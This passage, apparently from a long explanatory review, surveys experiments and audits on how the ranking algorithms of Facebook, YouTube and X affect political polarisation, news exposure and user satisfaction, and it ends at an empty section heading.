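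The researchers also chose, for ethical reasons, to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it. Reducing it after years of exposure may change little, even if that exposure did much to shape people's views. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long a person had been on Facebook, but their experiment lasted three months and can't show the effect of a decade of exposure. In a later experiment on X, switching on an algorithmic feed shifted some political attitudes, but switching it off did not.

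Kevin Munger, a political scientist, makes the more basic criticism that all these experiments measure effects on individual users, while he expects the largest effects to be on the people who produce content. Politicians and media companies watch which posts do well and make more like them. If the ranking favors angry posts, they will write angrier posts for everyone, including people with a chronological feed. Changing the feed for a few thousand people doesn't change those incentives, so both groups in the experiment see the angrier posts and comparing the groups can't reveal the effect.

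The project's later papers have not found large effects either. One team paid some users $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. The study began with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Iyer reports that leaving Facebook lowered affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. People who left knew less about recent news but were slightly better at recognising false stories, though the second result was not significant after the same correction. Since leaving the site for six weeks had so little effect, reordering its posts for three months was unlikely to have much. In July 2026 the project published an experiment that removed sources which repeatedly post falsehoods. According to the University of Technology Sydney's commentary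 *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), most users had seldom seen such sources, and removing them did not measurably change users' beliefs.

### The emergency rules of 2020

Around the election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, one of the measures its staff called "break the glass". The "normal" ranking in the experiments therefore differed somewhat from Facebook's usual one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not taken this into account. Readers might conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the protection came at least partly from emergency rules that the company later withdrew.

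*Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a letter of reply from the original authors. According to Courthouse News, Wagner, the project's observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly at the time but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

Random assignment protects the experiment from part of this criticism. The two groups used Facebook during the same weeks, so the comparison measures the difference between a chronological feed and the ranking Facebook was using then, though not the ranking it used in 2019 or uses now. The finding most in doubt is that the chronological feed increased untrustworthy content by more than two-thirds, because the emergency rules would have made the algorithmic feed unusually clean. Another paper from the project found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in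 the two weeks before the election, which suggests the rules were strong. The null result on polarisation is also narrower than it first appeared, since a chronological feed might have reduced polarisation relative to Facebook's ordinary ranking.

Facebook has also changed its ranking considerably at other times. In a working paper based on Meta's data for 2017 to 2019, Callum Shaw estimates that homophily, the tendency for news to travel between people with the same politics, rose by 117 per cent when Facebook updated its algorithm. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because it relies on the timing of the update rather than random assignment, but it covers a change that Meta made to everybody's feed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how the company then made news less visible, especially news from low-quality sources,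 and reversed this in 2025. Facebook has also added recommended posts from accounts that users do not follow, so the friend filter matters less than it did in 2014 or 2020.

### Offering people the other side's news

Reducing like-minded posts in people's feeds mostly led them to see more neutral posts. The economist Ro'ee Levy tried something closer to Sunstein's proposal in an experiment published in 2021 as *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through advertisements. He randomly offered some of them subscriptions to four liberal news outlets on Facebook, offered others subscriptions to four conservative outlets, and made no offer to the rest. Anyone could decline, and those who accepted got the outlets' posts in their ordinary feeds.

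Many people accepted outlets from the other side, and the offers changed which news sites they visited. About two months later, people offered opposing outlets felt less hostile towards the other party than people offered outlets from their own side. The difference was less than one degree on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100. Participants' opinions on political issues did not change.

Levy also found that Facebook was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets than from congenial ones, even when they had subscribed to both. This is better evidence about ranking than the 2015 figures, because the users had asked for both kinds of post. Facebook presumably learned from their clicks that they were less interested in the opposing outlets. If so, it followed their revealed preference over the one they had stated by subscribing, and few of them would have known.

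Levy's results do not really contradict those of Nyhan and colleagues. The like-minded experiment could not rule out a difference of less than a degree. Levy's participants also received news from their political opponents, while Nyhan's received a few more posts of every kind.

### How far the four links hold

The news people see on Facebook leans towards their own side, but extreme one-sidedness is uncommon. The first link therefore holds in a mild form for Facebook and remains unproven for people's news as a whole.

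Whether Facebook's ranking narrows the news people see has no single answer, because Facebook keeps changing the algorithm. The 2014 figures, Levy's experiment and Shaw's estimate all point to some narrowing by the algorithm. In the 2020 data, it increased segregation in one part of the site and reduced it in another. In most of these studies, friends, pages and groups account for more of the one-sidedness than the algorithm does. Users mostly choose those themselves, though Facebook's suggestions have some influence.

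Levy provides the clearest support for the third link, but the effect is tiny. The 2020 experiments make a large short-term effect on attitudes very unlikely, but they could have missed a slow effect or one that works through what politicians and publishers write. There is hardly any direct evidence on the fourth link, harm to society. Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on turnout, and the results rule out a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points, though turnout is only one of Sunstein's concerns.

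These results give little support to a rule forcing platforms to cut like-minded posts or return to chronological order. Neither change measurably reduced polarisation, and chronological order showed users more untrustworthy material. The results are more favourable to the milder remedy of offering people subscriptions to outlets with opposing views. Levy's participants could refuse the offer or unsubscribe later, so the autonomy objection barely applies. A platform could further respect their choice by showing them posts from the outlets they chose.

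## YouTube: experiments with slanted and balanced recommendations

In 2018 Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that YouTube kept leading people to more extreme versions of whatever they were watching. She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging to ones about ultramarathons. She thought YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

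Tufekci's rabbit hole claim goes further than Pariser's filter bubble claim. In a rabbit hole, viewers get more from the side they already favour, as they do in a filter bubble, but the videos also become more extreme as they go on watching. Her argument is partly about what YouTube recommends and partly about whether watching it changes people. Researchers have mostly tested the two parts separately.

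Some early studies seemed to support her. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, describes an automated crawler that started from videos about martial arts and tiny houses and reached conspiracy theories. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 72 million comments and found that people who commented on milder channels often moved on to far-right ones. But comments cannot show whether YouTube led people to those channels or they sought them out themselves.

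### A copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether slanted recommendations change people's opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and sorted them into liberal and conservative. They also collected YouTube's own recommendations for each video so they could rearrange them.

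A week after answering a survey about their opinions, participants came to the site and saw a first video. Liberals and conservatives got one from their own side, while the researchers picked a side at random for moderates. Participants had to watch at least 30 seconds before they could skip to the end. They chose each later video from four recommendations and saw up to five videos in total, which took 23 minutes on average. They took a second survey immediately afterward.

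The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two versions of the site. In the balanced version, two of the four recommendations came from the same side as the video the person had just watched and two from the other side. In the slanted version, three came from the same side and one from the other.

Three experiments used this design, one on gun control in 2021 and two on the minimum wage in 2022. A fourth, in 2024, used a different design. The four experiments recruited 8,883 people in total.

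The slanted version led conservatives to choose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often and liberals to choose them 6 points more often. In both versions, each group also picked videos from its own side 4 to 5 points more often than it would have by chance.

The slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions, which Liu and colleagues scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) by averaging the answers to five or eight questions. In one of the minimum wage experiments, the slanted version moved conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 in the same direction. There was no significant effect on opinions in the other minimum wage experiment or the one on gun control. As in the Meta experiments on Facebook, affective polarisation did not measurably change.

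The smallest effect these three experiments could reliably detect ranged from 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would occur if 16 per cent of people moved one step on every five-point question.

Slanted recommendations had a clearer effect on how long some people stayed on the site. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video stayed 4.9 minutes less with them. A company that ranks by watch time could therefore have a reason to slant its recommendations for some viewers, even if this changed nobody's mind.

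### How strong was the slant?

The difference between the two versions was smaller than "three to one" suggests, because the slant depended on the last video watched. Suppose a conservative starts with a conservative video and then picks at random from slanted recommendations. The second video has a 75 per cent chance of being conservative. If it is liberal, three of the next four recommendations will be liberal too, so the chance that the third video is conservative is only 62.5 per cent. By the fifth video, the chance is 53 per cent. The average over the four chosen videos is about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the balanced version, a difference of about half a video per person.

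Liu and colleagues point out that the choice of first video affected moderates in the slanted version, and that some of the estimated effects were two or three times the smallest effect of the algorithm they could have detected. They take this as a sign that the experiments were sensitive enough. But with random choices, changing the first video in the slanted version changes the side of about two of the five videos. If opinions shift in proportion to the number of videos, slanted recommendations should have about a quarter of the first video's effect, which is less than the experiments could reliably detect. The results therefore rule out a large effect from one session, but not a small one that might add up.

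The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment and directly tested the rabbit hole hypothesis. It gave 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, without letting them choose what came next. Some sequences became steadily more extreme and others stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect on opinions than the constant ones. Liu and colleagues had to construct the increasingly extreme sequences themselves, because the real recommendations they had collected led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

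Twenty-three minutes is a long exposure for an experiment of this kind. Liu and colleagues looked at a decade of comparable studies in the journal that published theirs and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is still very little compared with years of daily viewing. Results may also differ between services, as the experiment on X suggests.

### What YouTube recommends to different viewers

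Liu and colleagues collected recommendations that YouTube had not tailored to anyone's viewing history. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) studied personalised recommendations in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They created 100,000 automated accounts and had each one watch 100 videos from one of five political positions. They then recorded each account's homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for about 20 videos.

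The recommendations reflected what the accounts had watched. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5 per cent of the very right-wing accounts, and very left-wing for 58 per cent of the very left-wing ones. Among the first eight videos, the shares fell to 48 and 33.6 per cent, so other views were available too.

The videos showed little sign of becoming more extreme. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the average score of the very right-wing videos that very right-wing accounts watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail. However, the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical or conspiratorial rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36 per cent of accounts came across at least one such recommendation. The list is broad, with categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well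 as white nationalists.

Haroon and colleagues also concluded that the algorithm favoured the right, while Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) concluded the opposite in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. Both teams used accounts with invented political profiles, so their results may depend on which videos they picked to represent each side.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the viewing histories of real people. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The second always took the top "up next" recommendation, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth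 picked at random from the homepage. If YouTube were pulling people towards the extremes, the last three accounts should have ended up with more partisan videos than the first.

On average, following YouTube's recommendations led to less partisan videos than viewers chose for themselves. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist channels and largest for those who watched the most far-right material. This is compatible with Haroon's audit, because YouTube can recommend right-wing videos to a right-wing viewer that are still milder than the ones the viewer would have picked.

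The comparison has a weakness, because some of the videos in the real people's histories must have come from YouTube's recommendations, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes. The experiment shows what happens when somebody with a given history starts following YouTube's suggestions blindly, but it can't show how they came to have that history.

In a further test, accounts that had watched far-right channels switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history, to simulate a change in habits. After about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of any other moderate viewer. The homepage still included a few far-right videos after 90 videos.

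### How viewers reach extreme channels

If recommendations rarely lead people to extreme videos, people must find them in other ways. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, using a browser extension that recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended. They distinguished extremist channels from "alternative" ones, which are roughly those that oppose progressive politics without openly endorsing the far right.

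Only 6.1 per cent of participants watched any video from an extremist channel. People who subscribed to at least one such channel accounted for 85 per cent of the views, and about half of all views began with a link or search outside YouTube. Participants who had expressed hostile attitudes to women in a survey two years earlier watched more of these videos.

Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time.

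| Condition added | Participants | Video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| It was from a more extreme type of channel than the previous video | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

A single click is enough to meet all four conditions, so the last row overstates how many people went down a rabbit hole in Tufekci's sense. But 3 per cent of American adults is several million people, and the conditions exclude anybody who had subscribed to such channels after YouTube recommended them in earlier years.

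In 2019, YouTube changed its system to recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules. The company said that people then spent half as much time watching such videos through recommendations. Chen's data, Haroon's and Hosseinmardi's automated accounts, and Liu's experiments all come from after the change, and nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system. Tufekci may therefore have been right about how YouTube worked before the change.

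The best evidence on the earlier period comes from *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020), which used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers reached far-right videos from another YouTube video 36 per cent of the time and from the homepage 8 per cent of the time, so recommendations may have played a part in up to about 44 per cent of these views. The equivalent figure for mainstream left-wing channels was 51 per cent. Within long sessions, far-right videos were no more common towards the end than at the beginning. The far-right audience stayed small, though its share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 to 0.30 per cent.

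These records are evidence against a rabbit hole effect within a single evening. They are weaker evidence about a slow drift over months, and they don't include the recommendations people saw but ignored.

Extreme viewing is also very concentrated. In Chen's sample, 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. The same share of the roughly 6,000 people Liu and colleagues analysed in their first three experiments would be 36 people. Even if slanted recommendations had moved all 36 halfway across the opinion scale, the average would have shifted by only 0.003 of the scale's length. An experiment on the general public could therefore easily miss serious harm to a few susceptible people. Liu and colleagues also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, though the harm would be greatest there.

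### Feeding an account the news

Most people use YouTube for entertainment, so a feed that follows their habits may leave out public affairs altogether. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested two remedies on frequent YouTube users who had agreed to install a browser extension.

For one group, the extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes to signal an interest in news to YouTube. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. A second group saw a banner on YouTube about the benefits of following the news, with a button leading to its news section. A third group saw no change. The treatments lasted two weeks. The researchers analysed 1,188 of the 2,142 people they had recruited, and most of those left out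 had hardly used YouTube.

| News as a share of videos | Recommended before | Recommended during | Watched before | Watched during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News played in a hidden tab | 7.9% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 18.7% |
| Banner | 8.9% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| No change | 8.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

Changing the recommendations affected what people watched, but reminders had no such effect. In the week after the hidden videos stopped, news still made up 19 per cent of that group's recommendations but fell to 8.7 per cent of what they watched. That week included Christmas or New Year for most participants, which may explain some of the fall.

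The banner probably failed because it told people something they already believed. Before the experiment, participants rated the importance of following news and politics at 4.05 out of 5 on average, yet less than 5% of their viewing was news. YouTube had been following their revealed preference, meaning what they watched, rather than their stated one. The experiment shows that the revealed preference depended partly on what they were offered, as Sunstein argued.

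The hidden videos also made recommendations less one-sided, especially for conservatives, although people still chose more one-sided videos than YouTube recommended. Watching more news had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, political participation or the accuracy of people's beliefs. The evidence for this is weaker because the researchers compared people by how much news they had watched, which was partly their own choice.

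Yu and colleagues compare a platform that gives people only what they want to one that serves ice cream for breakfast. Their remedy is gentler than this suggests, because people could ignore the extra news, and those who received it did not use YouTube any less. But a platform that adopted it would face Hunter's question about who rates the outlets. Yu and colleagues chose 39 outlets using a ratings company's scores for reliability and political bias. That is reasonable for an experiment with volunteers, but it would be harder to defend if YouTube did it for everyone.

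## X: what people click, what they say they want and what the feed changes

Yu's participants said that following the news mattered to them, but they watched very little of it. A recommender system could have chosen what to show them based on either what they said or what they did. Researchers have compared the two most directly on X, which was called Twitter until July 2023. Its users can choose between two feeds. The Following feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, and in 2023 it showed the newest first. The default feed, For You, uses a ranking algorithm and includes posts from other accounts.

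### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that platforms often misjudge what users want by looking at what they do. A party host can make the same mistake when a guest eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. The researchers assume that the platform only wants its users to be happy. It can still serve them badly, because it sees what they do but has to guess what they value.

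In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, allowing for the time the impulsive self is likely to waste. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
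- *W* is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the authors call "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs *W*. Adding the two phases together gives

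items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish without making it any better.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| Any higher | 0 | 0 |

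Viewing rises by half while the value to the user falls to zero. If the platform goes any further, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They prove that whenever only moreishness changes, viewing peaks exactly where the user gains nothing.

More viewing can also be a good sign. If *p* stays at 0 but better content holds the reflective self's interest for 14 items instead of 10, the user views 14 items and gains 7. With a *p* of 0.8, the user also viewed 14 items but gained only 1. A platform that measures only the length of the visit cannot tell these cases apart. It also should not remove every post that hooks people, since those are sometimes the posts they value most.

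Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, though someone who enjoys an hour of gossip might object. They also assume that people can predict how much a visit will be worth to them, so in the model nobody keeps coming back to an app that on average makes them worse off. Real people can misjudge this and could lose more than they would in the model.

### What Twitter's ranking added

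Finding out whether a real feed has this problem requires asking people about the posts in it, as Smitha Milli and colleagues did for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. The extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that the person could not read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

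Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If it was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the author's opponents and how it affected their view of each side. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones.

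| Effect of engagement-based ranking | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

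Among political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.75. Ranked tweets made people feel more of every emotion the survey measured, including happiness, but anger increased the most. The researchers had predicted that people would feel happier and less angry, since the company wants them to come back.

Both sets of tweets reflected each person's choice of accounts to follow, so that choice alone cannot explain the difference. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. When asked, however, people only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they preferred the political tweets in the other set. This gap between behaviour and answers fits the two-selves model, although the study did not measure whether people regretted the extra time.

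### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the answers. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

This timeline was happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the one Twitter had chosen. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. The two timelines did not differ significantly in how they made people feel about either side.

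Both ways of ranking therefore had a drawback. People saw more anger and hostility when tweets were ranked by engagement, and may have seen less disagreement when tweets were ranked by stated preference. The stated-preference timeline is closer to a filter bubble in content, but it is a Daily Me because readers had approved or rejected each tweet themselves.

The conclusion is tentative because the researchers had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. A larger pool might include polite posts from people's opponents that they would welcome. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

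A small change to the method removed much of the drawback. Tweets could receive only three scores, so many tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline contained far fewer hostile tweets than either of the original two and did not show people more tweets from their own side. The designers' judgment affected the order only where users had expressed no preference between two tweets.

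The results also suggest that people aren't always more broad-minded on reflection than on impulse. Milli and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook, by Amanda Agan and others, in which engagement-based ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli's team found the reverse for politics. Many people apparently prefer their own political side even when they stop to think about it, so a feed based on their stated preferences might still be one-sided.

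### Learning from arguments

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest that people reply to posts that annoy them. This may explain why a system trained on their behaviour keeps supplying hostile posts from the other side, even if they don't want them. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users and asked each person how important they considered 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. They then used a language model to identify which of these values each post expressed.

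People generally followed accounts whose posts matched their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. X's ranking of those posts went slightly against users' values, with a correlation of −0.15. The table gives the correlations for each party.

| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
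| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts were a fairly good guide to people's values, but replies were not. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded actions, but according to code X published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post about border security may therefore get more posts about border security, argue with those too, and get still more.

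Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop directly, and their data on individual behaviour is limited to 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those actions were replies, the data includes only about 65 replies. The partisan gap in what the ranking favoured is better established, since it appeared again when they repeated the study. The feed may have changed since then. 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had adjusted the algorithm after the results came out and cut recommendations of rage-provoking content by a factor of ten.

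*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an alternative system that asks users how they prioritise the same kind of basic values and uses their answers to rank posts. This is a more practical way to follow stated preferences than asking about every post. But it could have the same drawback as Milli's third timeline, because people on opposite sides of politics often have different values.

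### Switching the feed on and off

None of these studies shows whether the ranking changes what people think. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to the For You feed or the chronological one, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

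Before the experiment, about three-quarters of the participants used the algorithmic feed and a quarter used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

| Effect in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
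| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of followed accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave higher priority to issues Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime. But they did not change parties or feel differently about the parties. The shift appeared to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed their views, but the sample was too small to be sure.

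The accounts people followed help explain why switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects. The For You feed showed people more posts by political activists, and some people new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that by the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who left the algorithm after years of using it kept following the accounts they had found through it.

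The ranking influences whom people choose to follow, so someone who switches to a chronological feed late may keep much of the feed they already had. This is a plausible reason why the chronological feed in the Meta experiment had no measurable effect on attitudes. It also weakens the distinction the Facebook studies relied on between what users choose and what the ranking adds, and it limits what people can expect from laws that make platforms offer a switch.

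The two groups may also have reacted differently because they were different kinds of people. Those who had been using the chronological feed had deliberately turned the algorithm off, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The effect of switching the algorithm on is well established for the kind of people who had avoided it, but it is less certain that everyone else changed in the same way when they first joined.

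### A push in one direction

In the Gauthier study, X's algorithm gave both Democrats and Republicans a slightly larger share of conservative posts, whereas a filter bubble would give each group more content from its own side. Conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3 per cent in their algorithmic feeds. For Republicans and independents, the share went from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent.

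The feed did look more like a bubble in its treatment of activists. For both groups, the algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. It also cut posts from news organisations by 58 per cent. A user could therefore see much less general-interest news, the loss Sunstein worried about, without seeing less from political opponents.

A feed that pushes all its users in the same direction can still drive the parties apart. If Republicans become more conservative on Ukraine while Democrats stay where they are, the gap between them widens, even though neither group has stopped seeing the other's views. A researcher who looked only for differences between users might miss the push, because every user gets it.

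Other audits have found similar tilts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used an experiment in which Twitter had kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that the default feed showed test accounts more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party.

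*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that, compared with the Following feed, X's For You feed increased right-leaning content by 22 per cent for left-leaning users and by 25 per cent for right-leaning users. It also reduced left-leaning content by 17 per cent for right-leaning users. An auditor who tested only right-leaning accounts would have found that the feed showed them more right-leaning content and less left-leaning content, and might have concluded that it created a filter bubble.

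The 2021 study found a tilt before Elon Musk, who later endorsed Trump, bought Twitter in October 2022, so his ownership alone doesn't explain it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which happened to be conservative content in the United States in 2023. In another country it might be something else. The German audit only partly supports this, because engagement did not fully explain the pattern and an unidentified factor connected with party also seemed to matter.

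### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one thing about the feed, whereas Gauthier's experiment changed many at once. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed and sent it to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features. These included hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

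The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days, and the extension then changed the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts so far down that people saw 91 per cent fewer of them. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, and people saw 23 per cent more. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be as low as 0.15 or as high as 4.06. In brief surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more,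 but these effects had gone by the end of the experiment. Most participants did not notice the extension affecting their experience.

The results are compatible with the null results from Facebook, where Nyhan and colleagues reduced everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs. Piccardi and colleagues instead targeted hostility from any source. For affective polarisation, the tone of political posts may matter more than which side they come from. If so, Milli's stated-preference timeline kept the wrong posts, because it kept attacks on the reader's opponents, and such attacks made people colder in the second experiment.

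The effect may be smaller in ordinary conditions. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello points out that the study took place during a heated election campaign and included only people who used X in a web browser. It also excluded people who saw little politics in their feeds.

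A longer experiment found a smaller effect on a broader measure. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used altered or ordinary feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers tested five alternative rankings. Two ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value and the other with posts that defied party stereotypes. The fifth added news from 95 reliable sources.

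Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in people's warmth towards the two parties fell by about 1.5 degrees. People spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X but slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, and they reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The rankings slightly improved relations between the parties but users enjoyed them slightly less, which is a small example of Sunstein's conflict between consumers and citizens.

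These rankings serve a social aim that their designers chose, which raises Hunter's question about who decides. Piccardi's classifier counted support for political violence, which few people would defend, towards the total that pushed a post down, but it also counted opposition to a deal with the other party, which is an ordinary political position. Requiring four of the eight features protects most such posts, but a platform that used the method on everybody would still need to justify the list.

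### What gets posted in the first place

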